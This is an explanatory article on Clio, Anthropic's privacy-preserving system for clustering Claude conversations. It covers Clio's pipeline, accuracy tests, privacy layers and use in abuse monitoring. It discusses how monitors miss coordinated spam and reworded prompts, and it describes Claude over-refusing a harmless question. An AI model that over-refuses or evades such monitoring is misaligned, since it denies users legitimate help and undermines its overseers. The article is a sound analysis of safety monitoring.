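# Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving analysis of Claude conversations, as an input to safeguards

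## What is Clio, and what was it meant to add to Anthropic's safeguards?

Clio is a system that the AI company Anthropic uses to study how people interact with Claude, its chatbot and family of AI models. Claude reads a large sample of conversations and summarises each one, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group, or cluster, a title and a short description. To see what people ask Claude for, an analyst can browse titles such as "Web and mobile application development" without opening a conversation. The name is short for "Claude insights and observations". Anthropic made the system public on 12 December 2024 and has called it Anthropic Insights since August 2026.

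Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe two uses for the system in *Clio*, the technical paper that introduced it. The first is to learn what people use Claude for. They ran Clio on a million conversations and found that coding, writing and research were the most common tasks. The second is safety, where Anthropic's staff used Clio to look for people misusing Claude and for faults in the systems meant to stop them.

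### The safeguards Anthropic already had

The Usage Policy is Anthropic's set of public rules on what people may do with Claude. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, was in force when Clio's first reported cases arose. It prohibits spam, malware, political campaigning and sexually explicit content, among other things. Some of its rules concern conduct rather than content. For example, users may not open several accounts to avoid detection or automate account creation. Anthropic reserved the right to slow, suspend or end the access of anyone who broke the rules. The team that enforced them was then called Trust and Safety, and is called Safeguards in the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*.

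Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse harmful requests. According to the company's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), enforcement staff and the fine-tuning teams, who shape a model's behaviour after its initial training, discuss what Claude should and should not do. When tests or monitoring turn up bad answers, the teams can change the reward models that score Claude's answers during training, or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives. They do not want Claude to refuse to discuss every delicate subject. For conversations about self-harm, Anthropic took advice from ThroughLine, a crisis-support organisation, so that Claude would answer with care instead of refusing.

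Before releasing a model, staff test how it handles prohibited topics, including in ambiguous requests and long conversations. For the most serious dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they work with government bodies and private companies to find out how much help the model could give.

Once the model is in use, safety classifiers monitor its conversations. These are models, separate from the Claude answering the user, that flag likely breaches of the Usage Policy. Anthropic builds them from Claude models and runs several at once, each assigned a particular kind of harm. When a classifier flags a conversation, the system may add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop Claude from answering. According to Anthropic's help page *Our Approach to User Safety*, the company may also temporarily make its detection more sensitive for users who repeatedly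 break the rules.

As a last step, a small number of authorised staff may read flagged conversations, and Anthropic can then warn the user or close the account. Tamkin and colleagues note that Anthropic generally does not ban people for a single violation of its rule against explicit content.

Much of this detail comes from August 2025, eight months after Clio's publication, so some of the safeguards may be newer than Clio. The main layers were already in place, since the 2024 paper mentions refusal training, pre-release testing, classifiers that detect and block, manual review and account removal.

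### How such safeguards go wrong

Classifiers can flag harmless conversations (false positives) or miss harmful ones (false negatives). In 2024 Anthropic's classifiers sometimes flagged people who wanted help with their own résumés, probably because résumés are full of personal information and the Usage Policy forbids using Claude to track people. They also often missed requests to translate sexually explicit text, which the policy prohibits.

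An over-refusal occurs when Claude declines a request it should have answered. Suppose a parent asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, and Claude declines because the answer involves toxic gas. The over-refusal is Claude's mistake rather than a classifier's, whether or not a classifier flagged the exchange. As Tamkin and colleagues point out, a classifier may also miss a harmful request that Claude then refuses, so a count of false negatives is not a count of harmful answers.

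Coordinated abuse is prohibited activity spread over many accounts, where each conversation may look acceptable by itself. In late September 2024, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using Claude to produce search engine spam. Many accounts were asking for search keywords on the same topic. Asking for keywords is ordinary marketing work, and no single conversation broke the Usage Policy, but the coordination between accounts did.

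### The gap Clio was built to fill

Nearly all of these layers depend on somebody having identified the harm beforehand. For example, before Anthropic let Claude operate a desktop computer in October 2024, its staff worked out that the feature could help spammers and built new detection methods in time for the launch. Tamkin and colleagues point out that benchmarks and red-teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, can only cover problems "we think to look for". There is no obvious limit to the problems testers would have to look for in an assistant that people use for everything from debugging code to planning weddings.

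The team that built Clio ran into this limit early. *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything* (Field, 2025), a profile of the team in The Verge, reports that the team relied on pre-release tests when Anthropic was preparing to launch Claude in 2023. Thousands and later millions of people then began using Claude, and the team had no way to tell what they were using it for.

Even a perfect spam classifier would find nothing to flag in a single request for keywords, because none of the keyword conversations was a violation on its own. Extra scrutiny for repeat offenders would not help either, since it begins only after earlier violations.

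Tamkin and colleagues give several reasons why staff cannot read the conversations themselves on any useful scale. Users send millions of messages a day, the reading is repetitive, and some of the material could distress readers. Above all, users confide sensitive personal and business matters to Claude. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, described the dilemma to Field as a trade-off between insight and users' privacy. Clio was an attempt to get a good deal of both by having a model do the reading.

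Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the system, called the company's older methods "top-down" and the new one "bottom-up". Top-down methods start from a list of harms and check for each, while bottom-up methods group conversations by what they have in common and leave people to notice which groups look wrong. Tamkin and colleagues imagine an analyst who browses the clusters about writing, finds a large one titled "Formulaic content generation for SEO" (search engine optimisation) and passes it on for review, without having had to suspect spam first.

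Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) counts keyword filters as top-down too. A filter that looks for fixed strings fails when an abuser rewords the prompt. Clio groups requests by meaning, and Tamkin and colleagues report that several of the abusive networks they found had used formats that string matching would have missed.

The contrast is still one of degree, because someone at Anthropic writes the question that Claude answers about each conversation, and its wording shapes the clusters. Before the 2024 US elections, staff had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then ran Clio only on those, without deciding in advance what they would find.

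Anthropic compares Clio to Google Trends, the public tool that shows how often people search for a subject without showing who searched. The comparison fits Clio's research use, in which analysts see only aggregated clusters, but not its use in enforcement. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company runs a different version for enforcement, and a few authorised staff can trace its results back to individual accounts.

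Clio was meant to guide Anthropic's existing safeguards by helping reviewers identify which accounts to review and helping classifier developers find where their models were failing. It does not block anything itself. Tamkin and colleagues treat its clusters as leads that a person must check, and in 2024 Anthropic took no automatic action against users based on a cluster alone.

It is less clear how central Clio became to the safeguards. In its August 2025 account of them, Anthropic lists Clio under monitoring, as a tool for measuring how people use Claude, and adds that research based on it can inform the guardrails. For computer use and cyber misuse, the company relies on another technique, hierarchical summarisation, to catch behaviour that looks harmful only in aggregate. This technique condenses individual interactions into summaries, then examines the summaries for account-level problems.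 Yet Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that after the 2024 paper Anthropic had made it an "important part of our safety monitoring stack". The two accounts are compatible, but neither includes a figure for how much abuse Anthropic finds through Clio and how much by other means.

The account of the gap Clio was meant to fill also comes from Anthropic. Axios drew on the company's announcement. Field interviewed the team at length, but public relations staff stayed with her throughout, and the company did not let her see where the team works.

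### Who built it, and the change of name

Clio came from Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, a research group that studies how AI affects people, rather than from enforcement. By Field's count, the team had nine members in December 2025, in a company of more than 2,000. Alex Tamkin proposed the idea and built a first working version with Ganguli. McCain then built the system that could handle large volumes, ran most of the experiments and led the consultations with civil society groups. The groups' comments led to wider testing in languages other than English, among other changes. The paper has 21 authors, all at Anthropic.

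Tamkin and colleagues do not present the underlying technique as new. Other researchers had recently built tools that cluster large collections of text and summarise the results, and one group had already sorted 80,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot into categories of use. Tamkin and colleagues claim that their analysis, which covered millions of data points from direct traffic on a major AI assistant, was the first of its depth and scale.

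On 24 August 2026 Anthropic added a note to its original post giving the system's new name, Anthropic Insights. The system is the same one, and Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) refers readers to the 2024 paper for a detailed description. In a pilot that spring, outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each designed a study of roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the aggregated results. Anthropic also disclosed that when a study finds clusters that show violations of its rules, its standard practice is to pass the aggregated data to its Safeguards team.

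In their 2024 paper, Tamkin and colleagues report three ways Clio had already improved Anthropic's safety systems. Staff used it to find coordinated abuse, investigating suspicious clusters until they could identify and remove the accounts behind them. They also used it to watch for unexpected harms after the launch of Claude's computer-use feature and in the months before the 2024 American elections. Finally, they checked the safety classifiers by looking for clusters where the classifiers' flags didn't match Claude's ratings of how concerning the conversations were.

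## How does Clio turn conversations into labelled clusters, and how accurate are they?

Clio summarises the conversations, converts the summaries into numbers so that a standard algorithm can group them, and names the resulting clusters. Claude then sorts the named clusters into broader ones. The 2024 version used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompts and enough of the settings for researchers at Google to build their own versions. According to Anthropic, the prompts were still substantially the same as of August 2026.

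### Choosing the conversations

Anthropic sampled conversations in two ways. In the first, staff sampled Claude's replies at random, kept only the latest sampled reply from each conversation, and gave Clio the transcript up to that point. This method gives long conversations more weight, because a conversation with forty replies has far more chances of being selected than one with two. In the second, staff sampled whole conversations, and each counted equally.

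The million-conversation survey of everyday use and a study of safety classifiers, which covered 500,000 conversations, used the second method. A comparison between languages, which covered about 2.3 million conversations, used the first. A topic that people discuss at length would therefore look more common in the language comparison than in the survey, even if equally many conversations included it.

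An analyst interested in one subject can first narrow the sample with a text filter or by having Claude 3 Haiku answer a yes/no question about each conversation. For the runs before the 2024 elections, the question was whether a conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". The loose wording lets in many harmless conversations but makes it less likely that a relevant one is missed. Tamkin and colleagues give no error rate for this screening step, and a conversation wrongly marked "no" never reaches the later stages.

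### From conversation to summary

Claude 3 Haiku next extracts facets, which are attributes that analysts later use to group and compare conversations. These include the user's overall request, the task, the languages used and the concern score, a rating of potential harm from 1 to 5. Ordinary software can compute simpler facets, such as the number of turns.

For a summary facet, Anthropic prompts Claude to write at most two sentences, in English whatever the language of the conversation, and without personal details. Anthropic also instructs Claude to assume neither good nor bad faith and to be specific about harmful subjects. The answer's opening words, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to", are supplied and Claude completes the sentence, so the summaries all have much the same form and are easier to compare.

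Tamkin and colleagues illustrate the process with conversations from WildChat, a public dataset of about a million exchanges with OpenAI's models, collected by offering people free access. One user wanted a caption for a short social media video on why small local businesses should use video marketing. Claude summarised this as a request for a caption for a reel about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses. The summary is nearly right, but it replaces "video marketing" with "digital marketing". The grouping and naming steps use only the summaries, so they cannot recover that detail.

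### Grouping the summaries

Clio turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that act as coordinates. The model that produces the embeddings, all-mpnet-base-v2, was trained to give texts with similar meanings nearby coordinates. For example, "Write a caption for my bakery's video" and "I need text to go with a clip of my café" share few words, but their embeddings should be close together.

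*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which describes a simplified Clio built at Google, explains that the summary comes first because two conversations can have the same content but very different structures, and summarising them brings their embeddings closer. The choice of facet also affects the grouping. The caption lands near other captions if Claude describes the user's request, but near other short, hastily typed messages if Claude describes the user's prompting style.

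An algorithm called k-means then divides the summaries into k clusters, with k set by Anthropic. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres and assigns every summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average position of its members, reassigns the summaries, and repeats until the clusters stop changing. This aims to minimise the total squared distance between summaries and their centres. Every summary ends up in exactly one cluster, even if it fits none of them well.

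Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well, although conversation topics have few natural boundaries. The boundaries it draws are therefore partly arbitrary, and Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. Small differences in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic across several clusters, and several small topics can end up in the same cluster. Anthropic estimates that, as of May 2026, roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, covered more than one topic. Clio still assigns each of these to a single cluster.

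In practice k, the number of clusters, can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret because they would help an abuser work out how much coordinated activity could go on without forming its own cluster. Liu and colleagues chose k so that clusters averaged about 150 conversations. For research use, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations.

In a second Google paper, *CALLIOPE*, Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues (2026) object to any use of embeddings. They argue that the pipeline wastes information because a language model writes a detailed summary, the embedding compresses it into a fixed set of numbers, and a language model must then reconstruct what the members of each cluster have in common. They add that embeddings work poorly on topics that emerged after the embedding model was trained. If they are right, Clio would have more trouble grouping a new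 kind of scam with its own slang than a familiar one.

In Cohen and colleagues' alternative, a language model proposes topics from a list of frequent keywords and then assigns each summary directly to a topic. On a dataset of about a million short utterances, they put the cost at about $175, compared with about $40 for Urania, an embedding-based system with formal privacy guarantees. They also tested their own version of Clio, but their written findings compare the new method with Urania. Their objection to Clio is plausible, but they give no figure for how much the problem worsens Clio's clusters.

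### Naming the clusters

Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes a two-sentence description of each cluster and then a title of at most ten words. It works from 50 summaries drawn at random from the cluster, plus the 50 summaries outside the cluster that are closest to its centre, so that Claude can see what the title has to exclude. For example, if Claude saw only a cluster of requests for captions, it might choose the title "Help with social media". If the nearby summaries are about posting schedules and hashtags, that title would also cover them, so Claude needs a more specific one.

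The WildChat request went into a cluster titled "Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics". Titles in this facet are phrased as commands because the prompt requires it. The prompt also encourages Claude to name harmful subjects plainly, which can make a cluster sound worse than the typical conversation in it.

A sample of 50 summaries covers half of a cluster of 100 conversations but only a small part of a cluster of several thousand. If 2% of the conversations in a large cluster were about something different from the rest, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 36% of the time, and Claude would write the title from summaries that included none of them.

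### Building the hierarchy and the map

Thousands of clusters are hard to browse, so Clio arranges them into a hierarchy. The full list might be too long for Claude to process at once, so Clio first embeds each cluster's title and description and uses k-means to form neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters. For each neighbourhood, Claude proposes broader categories, taking into account the nearest clusters outside it. Claude then merges duplicate proposals from different neighbourhoods and assigns every cluster to the category that fits best. Clio shuffles the list of categories before each assignment so that their order does not bias the choice. Finally, Claude renames each category to match the clusters assigned to it, and the process repeats for the next level. Tamkin and colleagues also tried established hierarchical clustering algorithms, which gave worse results.

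The number of clusters shrinks by the same ratio at each level:

$$\frac{n_l}{n_{l-1}} = \left(\frac{n_{\text{top}}}{n_{\text{base}}}\right)^{1/(L-1)}$$

Here $n_l$ is the number of clusters at level $l$, $n_{\text{base}}$ and $n_{\text{top}}$ are the numbers at the bottom and top levels, and $L$ is the number of levels. With 1,000 base clusters, 10 top clusters and three levels, the ratio is (10/1,000)^(1/2), or 0.1, so the levels contain 1,000, 100 and 10 clusters. With four levels, the ratio would be about 0.215, giving 1,000, 215, 46 and 10. These numbers are targets, since the prompts allow Claude to return between 0.5 and 1.5 times the requested number of categories.

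At the middle level, the caption request falls under "Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms", and at the top under "Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs". The top title suits this user, who was writing about business. It would suit a request for a birthday photo caption less well, but both requests would fall under it because Clio assigns whole clusters to categories.

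Other top-level titles convey very little. A WildChat question about epistemology and another about reducing the load on a graphics processor both fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". Someone looking for abuse would have to search the lower levels.

Analysts can browse the hierarchy as a tree or view the clusters on a two-dimensional map. The map is made with UMAP, an algorithm that reduces the 768 coordinates to two and is designed to keep neighbours together. The map has no effect on the clusters.

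Analysts can colour the map by another facet, such as language, the share of conversations in which Claude refused, or the rate at which safety classifiers flagged them. Clio combines facets by using one to form the clusters and the others to provide a figure for each cluster. In a cluster of harmless requests, a high refusal rate may point to over-refusal, and a high flag rate to false positives. A sidebar also shows how a cluster's make-up has changed over time.

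### What a run costs

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Extracting the facet accounts for $45.00, naming the clusters for $3.75 and building the hierarchy for $0.06. They assume an average of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) per conversation and 100 conversations per cluster.

They call the estimate rough, and it looks low even on those assumptions. Naming 1,000 clusters from 100 summaries each, at 100 tokens per summary, would require 10 million tokens of input, but the estimate allows for only one million. The other nine million would add $27. The estimate also covers only one facet. With the published prompt, Claude answers one question at a time, so each further question would mean reading all the conversations again, at a cost of about $32.50. Even with several facets,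 a run on 100,000 conversations would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most, far less than paying people to read them.

### What the accuracy tests found

All published accuracy figures for Clio itself come from Anthropic, because outsiders cannot compare its clusters with the underlying conversations. To test the system, Tamkin and colleagues reviewed the output of individual stages by hand. They also ran the main stages together on synthetic conversations whose subjects they already knew.

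| Test | Ordinary conversations | Flagged or concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate summaries, by hand review | 93% | 98% |
| Accurate titles of base clusters, by hand review | 99% | 96% |
| Accurate titles of higher-level clusters, by hand review | 95% | 99% |
| Synthetic conversations matched to the right category | 94% | 84% |

Reviewers read 200 conversations and judged whether Claude's summary of each was accurate. Half were a random sample from Claude.ai, and half were conversations whose last turn Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. Overall, 96% of the summaries were accurate, with 93% accurate in the random sample and 98% in the flagged one. The difference is only five conversations, so it is weak evidence that Claude summarises flagged conversations better.

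Most errors occurred in long conversations with several topics, where Claude left out some of the user's requests. It typically kept the more harmful ones, if there were any. This helps staff search for abuse, but it would distort a study of what people mostly use Claude for.

Reviewers checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 base clusters, 100 built from random conversations and 83 from flagged ones. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these errors were subtle, such as placing a request to analyse a company's stock in a cluster about business case studies. Most of the inaccurate titles for flagged clusters were too generic about the type of harm, which is a drawback for staff deciding which clusters to investigate.

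Clio could split similar conversations across several clusters even if it misplaces few of them. If it spread a spam campaign evenly over five clusters, every conversation might fit its cluster's title, and the review would find no errors. But each cluster would show only a fifth of the campaign, making it easier for staff to overlook.

Liu and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the cluster descriptions from their simplified Clio summarised individual conversations in a public dataset. The average was below 1.4. The score does not measure Anthropic's system, and it does not contradict the hand review, because a title can be true of every conversation in a cluster and still omit nearly everything a particular user asked for. This is another reason to treat clusters only as leads.

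### Ordinary and concerning topics

For the synthetic test, Tamkin and colleagues wrote a list of broad categories. A version of Claude without the usual training to refuse harmful requests divided these into narrower subjects. Claude then wrote opening messages on each subject, varying their length, tone and language, and continued the conversations as if it were answering a real user. This produced 19,476 ordinary conversations in 20 categories, such as financial planning, and 19,488 concerning conversations in 18 categories, such as illegal drug manufacture. Both sets were spread evenly across 15 languages.

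Clio summarised and clustered the conversations without knowing the categories. The team then supplied the list of broad categories, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of them. Of the ordinary conversations, 94% ended up in the category the team had generated them from, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. Accuracy fell to 84% for concerning conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues do not break that figure down by language.

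They suggest three reasons for the drop. Claude may have been evasive when it processed harmful material. It may also have been evasive when it wrote the test conversations, which would have made them poorer examples of their categories. Some categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health practices, so a reasonable assignment could count as an error. The last two are faults in the test, so to the extent they caused the drop, 84% understates how well Clio would handle real conversations. The high score for summaries of flagged conversations also suggests that 84% is an underestimate.

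Even so, 84% is the more relevant figure for safeguards, because concerning conversations are the ones the Safeguards team needs to find. The error rate for these is 16% instead of 6%, so about 3,100 of the 19,488 concerning conversations ended up in the wrong category. Staff choose which clusters to investigate largely from their titles, so a person looking for one kind of abuse may never see a request that Clio filed under the wrong subject.

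The 94% and 84% figures also don't measure how often Clio would put a harmful request in a harmless-looking cluster, which may be the most serious kind of error. Tamkin and colleagues tested ordinary and concerning conversations separately, and every category in the concerning set described something harmful, so a mistake could move a conversation from one harmful category to another but not to a harmless one. In real traffic, harmful requests are mixed with a much larger number of ordinary ones.

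The task was also easier because Clio was given the right list of categories, which analysts don't have when they look for unexpected problems. Tamkin and colleagues therefore also let Clio create its own categories and judged the results by inspection, without calculating an accuracy score. Most of the results were sensible. For example, the largest group of conversations about academic cheating fell under "assist with academic cheating and avoiding detection". However, Clio put many questions about geopolitics into a category that combined explaining complex topics with fixing technology.

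### Questions about behaviour and emotion

The tests of summaries and clusters measured whether Clio correctly identified what a conversation was about. In August 2026, Anthropic cautioned that the published accuracy figures apply only to topic facets. The 2024 paper had not validated facets that require Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state, and Anthropic advised against citing the paper's figures to support clusters based on those facets.

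This limits what the figures can support in safeguards work. Claude could be much worse at judging behaviour, as in "Claude refused without good reason", than at describing a topic, as in "The user asked which cleaning products are dangerous to mix". The concern score is also a judgement, but Tamkin and colleagues checked it separately against human ratings of the 200 conversations they had reviewed by hand.

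In its account of the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic (2026) explains that a poorly worded question can also put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that such errors are hard to catch because researchers cannot read the conversations. Anthropic's own researchers deal with this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside teams tested theirs on WildChat, where they could compare Clio's answers with the original text. Some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use. Anthropic removed one facet from the Oxford team's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

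There is some evidence that Claude can judge more than a conversation's topic. METR found that Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks would take correlated with times recorded in an earlier study of developers. In a study of its programming tool, Claude Code, Anthropic had a model label each session by what the user was trying to accomplish, then compared the labels with automatic records of whether any code had changed. Code had changed in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying it. Checks like these require an independent record, and no automatic log records whether a refusal was justified or a user was upset.

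## Which privacy protections does Clio apply, and which are lifted for enforcement?

Clio's summaries and cluster titles are free text, so any of them could repeat a user's name, employer or illness. When Anthropic runs Clio for research, four layers of protection separate the analyst from the conversations. For enforcement, Anthropic turns off two of these layers and lets authorised staff trace the results to accounts.

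Tamkin and colleagues count information as private if it could identify a person, a small group such as a village of 100 people, or a particular organisation such as a business with 15 staff. They considered two formal guarantees, k-anonymity and differential privacy, but found them difficult to apply to rich text. Under k-anonymity, every record must look the same as at least k − 1 others. Differential privacy sets a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output, usually by adding random noise. Anthropic instead combined several imperfect safeguards and measured how much private information got through. Google's Urania does have formal guarantees, so the difficulty can be overcome.

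### The four layers in research use

The first layer of protection is the summary, where Anthropic instructs Claude to leave out names, places, phone numbers and email addresses, and to avoid proper nouns. If a user in Leeds wants help with a letter to a landlord called Mr Okafor about damp, the summary should mention only a letter to a landlord about damp. The instruction applies only to open-ended facets, since a concern score is a single digit and can't contain a name.

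Clio then applies aggregation thresholds, keeping a cluster only if it contains enough conversations and enough separate accounts. The account threshold matters because one person can have hundreds of similar conversations. If a novelist discussed the same manuscript with Claude 600 times, those conversations might fill a whole cluster, and Clio would discard it because they all came from one account.

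Anthropic did not publish the minimums in 2024 but gave some figures the following year. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), which describes how people and businesses use Claude, included a cluster of user requests only if it contained at least 500 conversations from at least 250 accounts. In August 2026 Anthropic added that it merges clusters too small to meet the minimums alone, so some published clusters combine separate activities. It plans to raise the minimums substantially in future studies.

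The third layer is the cluster description. Tamkin and colleagues state that they again instruct Claude to omit private information here, but the naming prompt in their appendix doesn't contain this instruction. It may belong in the prompt's slot for requirements that vary by facet, though readers can't confirm this from the published text, where the only example for that slot concerns the grammar of the title.

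In the last step, Claude 3.5 Sonnet acts as a privacy auditor. It reads each cluster's title and description, writes a justification and gives a rating from 1 to 5. Clio removes clusters that score 1 or 2. This step is meant to catch clusters that are large enough to pass the thresholds but still too specific. For example, hundreds of applicants to one small fellowship programme could form a cluster whose title names the programme.

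Three of these layers depend on Claude's judgement, so their mistakes could coincide. If Claude doesn't recognise a detail as identifying when it summarises a conversation, it may miss the same detail when it audits the cluster. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The thresholds are a simple count and don't depend on Claude's judgement.

### The privacy scale and its tests

| Score | What the text could identify | Example |
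|---|---|---|
| 1 | An individual or a very small group | A request for advice on a résumé that includes the person's name |
| 2 | A specific organisation or community | A jingle for a start-up called Golden Gate Widgets and Gadgets |
| 3 | A few thousand people | An email inviting family to visit Springfield, Ohio |
| 4 | Someone, but only with a lot of extra context | Recipes for the regulars at a beachside coffee shop |
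| 5 | Nobody | An analogy to explain lists and sets in Python |

The scale measures how identifiable people are, regardless of how sensitive the subject is. In the auditor's prompt, a sample discussion of severe suicidal thoughts scores 5, while a sample request for help with a named bubble tea shop's website scores 2. This suits a safety tool, because removing sensitive subjects would remove the clusters about self-harm and abuse. It also means that a cluster could reveal something damaging about a whole community without identifying any member. Tamkin and colleagues list such violations of group privacy among the remaining risks.

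To test the layers, Anthropic had the auditor score text at three stages of a run on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations and about 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2. Almost all the cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4.

The sample size is uncertain because the main text gives 5,000 conversations, while the paper's list of experimental runs gives 25,000 for the same test. The team may have drawn 25,000 conversations and scored 5,000 of them, but they do not explain the difference. The first two percentages would be fairly precise with either sample size.

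Sample size matters more for the clusters, because the team doesn't report how many there were. At 100 conversations per cluster, the figure the team assumed when estimating costs, 5,000 conversations would produce about 50 clusters and 25,000 would produce about 250. Finding no private information in 50 clusters is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost 6%. With 250 clusters, the limit falls to about 1.2%. A large run can produce thousands of clusters, so even a 1% rate would mean dozens with private information. However, the team seems to have taken the cluster measurement before the auditor removed anything, in which case the final rate should be lower.

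All these figures depend on the auditor's accuracy, which the team tested on 1,237 examples. Of these, 607 were harmless descriptions of real Clio clusters, and 630 were similar descriptions to which people and models had added fictional private details such as names and addresses. The auditor classified 98% correctly, so it made about 25 errors. Tamkin and colleagues do not report how many of the errors were private examples that the auditor passed. If all of them were, it would have missed about 4% of the private examples.

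The examples were also all written like cluster descriptions, whereas the 10% figure comes from raw conversations, which are longer and messier. The fall from 10% to zero is good evidence that the layers remove obvious identifiers, but weaker evidence that they remove harmless-looking details that identify someone only in combination.

A writer quoted in jmason.ie's *Research highlight* (2026) was "mildly surprised" that Anthropic, with its money and scientific maturity, had not used a provable definition of privacy. The writer had still thought Clio's privacy layers relatively reasonable, and differential privacy perhaps overkill. These remarks introduced a paper on extracting private information from this kind of system.

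### What Anthropic lifts for enforcement

Tamkin and colleagues write that, for safety work, Anthropic does not apply the aggregation thresholds or the auditor, and it can link the results to individual accounts. They do not mention lifting the instructions to omit private details, so those probably stay in place.

| | Research use | Enforcement use |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to omit private details | Yes | Probably |
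| Aggregation thresholds | Yes | No |
| Privacy auditor | Yes | No |
| Links from results to accounts | No | Yes, for authorised staff |
| Access to individual conversations | No | Yes, for authorised staff |
| Traffic covered in 2024 | Claude.ai Free and Pro | Also some API traffic |

Both of the missing layers would hinder enforcement. A spammer with ten accounts might never reach a minimum that Anthropic had set to protect privacy. A cluster about harassing a named woman would score 1, so the auditor would delete it even though the Safeguards team needed to see it. Finding a violation would also be of little use if the team couldn't tell which accounts to close.

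The remaining instructions protect users less in enforcement than in research. They keep names out of the titles that staff browse, but an authorised person can open the conversations behind a title.

### Who can see what

Clio processes raw conversations in a secure computing environment, and only the clusters leave it. A small number of authorised staff can enter that environment and open the individual records in a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues do not say how many staff have this access or describe any outside check on how they use it.

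Clio's "traces" feature lets someone using Clio open representative examples from a cluster. Anthropic provides it when the data are not sensitive, as with WildChat or synthetic conversations. For real users' data, Anthropic restricts access to employees with "an authorized business need". Tamkin and colleagues give Trust and Safety staff as an example, so other employees may also qualify.

In the post announcing Clio, Tamkin and colleagues give the example of a cluster titled "generate misleading content for campaign fundraising emails". Safeguards staff who found such a cluster could identify the accounts behind it, review them and take action under Anthropic's terms. Authorised staff could already read conversations that other systems had flagged. Clio also lets them select conversations for review based on similarity to other conversations.

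The rule against automatic action on clusters alone protects innocent people who end up in a suspicious cluster. If 1,000 people had each contributed one conversation to a cluster, then at the 3% error rate from the manual review, banning all of them would punish about 30 whose conversations did not clearly belong there. The announcement describes this rule as Anthropic's practice "at this time", not as a permanent commitment. The announcement also leaves open whether software could act on a cluster combined with another signal, such as a classifier's flag.

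Enforcement use also covers more customers. The research published in 2024 covered only the Free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, not business customers. For safety investigations, Anthropic also ran Clio on some traffic from its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own products. Only authorised staff could see those results. Anthropic excluded certain accounts, including trusted organisations with zero data retention agreements, under which it does not store their conversations.

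The research has also widened to include API transcripts, which Appel and colleagues analysed in 2025 to learn how businesses use Claude. In the 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic excluded Team, Enterprise and API customers. It drew the Claude Code sessions only from consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

### What Anthropic tells the public

Tamkin and colleagues write in the announcement's explanation of how Clio works that "only the higher-level clusters are visible to human analysts". This is true when Clio is used for research but not when it is used for enforcement. They acknowledge later in the post that enforcement may require staff to review individual accounts, and they refer readers to the paper for more. But anyone who read only the explanation would wrongly conclude that the limit also applies to enforcement.

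Anthropic's current help page is clearer about this distinction. Its promise that employees cannot see raw conversations applies only when Anthropic uses Clio for research or to study overall product use. The page also mentions the separate enforcement version, but not that this version omits the thresholds and the auditor. A user would have to read the 2024 paper to learn that.

Research findings can also lead to enforcement. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), the Safeguards team receives aggregated data on violations from studies, which do not identify accounts. The team would therefore need a separate investigation to find the users involved. Anthropic does not report how often the data lead to such an investigation.

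Imperial College London's 2026 privacy audit covered only the clusters prepared for outside researchers. Anthropic left its internal use of the system out of the threat model, the list of risks the auditors tested against, so the audit provides no evidence about the enforcement version.

According to an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company also detached flagged conversations from user IDs before training models on them. It could restore the link if it needed to enforce its rules against the user responsible.

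### The civil liberties objection

Anyone with access to a system that sorts millions of private conversations by subject could use it to watch people as well as to catch spammers. Tamkin and colleagues warn that misuse of Clio could interfere with privacy or civil liberties, and that users who find such a system invasive may lose trust in AI assistants.

This worry is greater with Clio than with a safety classifier, because Clio's clusters cover whatever people talk about, including lawful political views and medical problems. The clusters that staff reviewed before the 2024 US elections included ordinary subjects such as how the political system works. A person who expects this kind of analysis may decide not to ask Claude about an illness or a dispute with an employer, even if no human would have read the conversation. Tamkin and colleagues do not measure how common that reaction is.

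The team consulted civil society groups about Clio's potential for research on AI governance, as well as users' privacy and the possibility that governments would seek access to the data. The team clarified its privacy mechanisms as a result.

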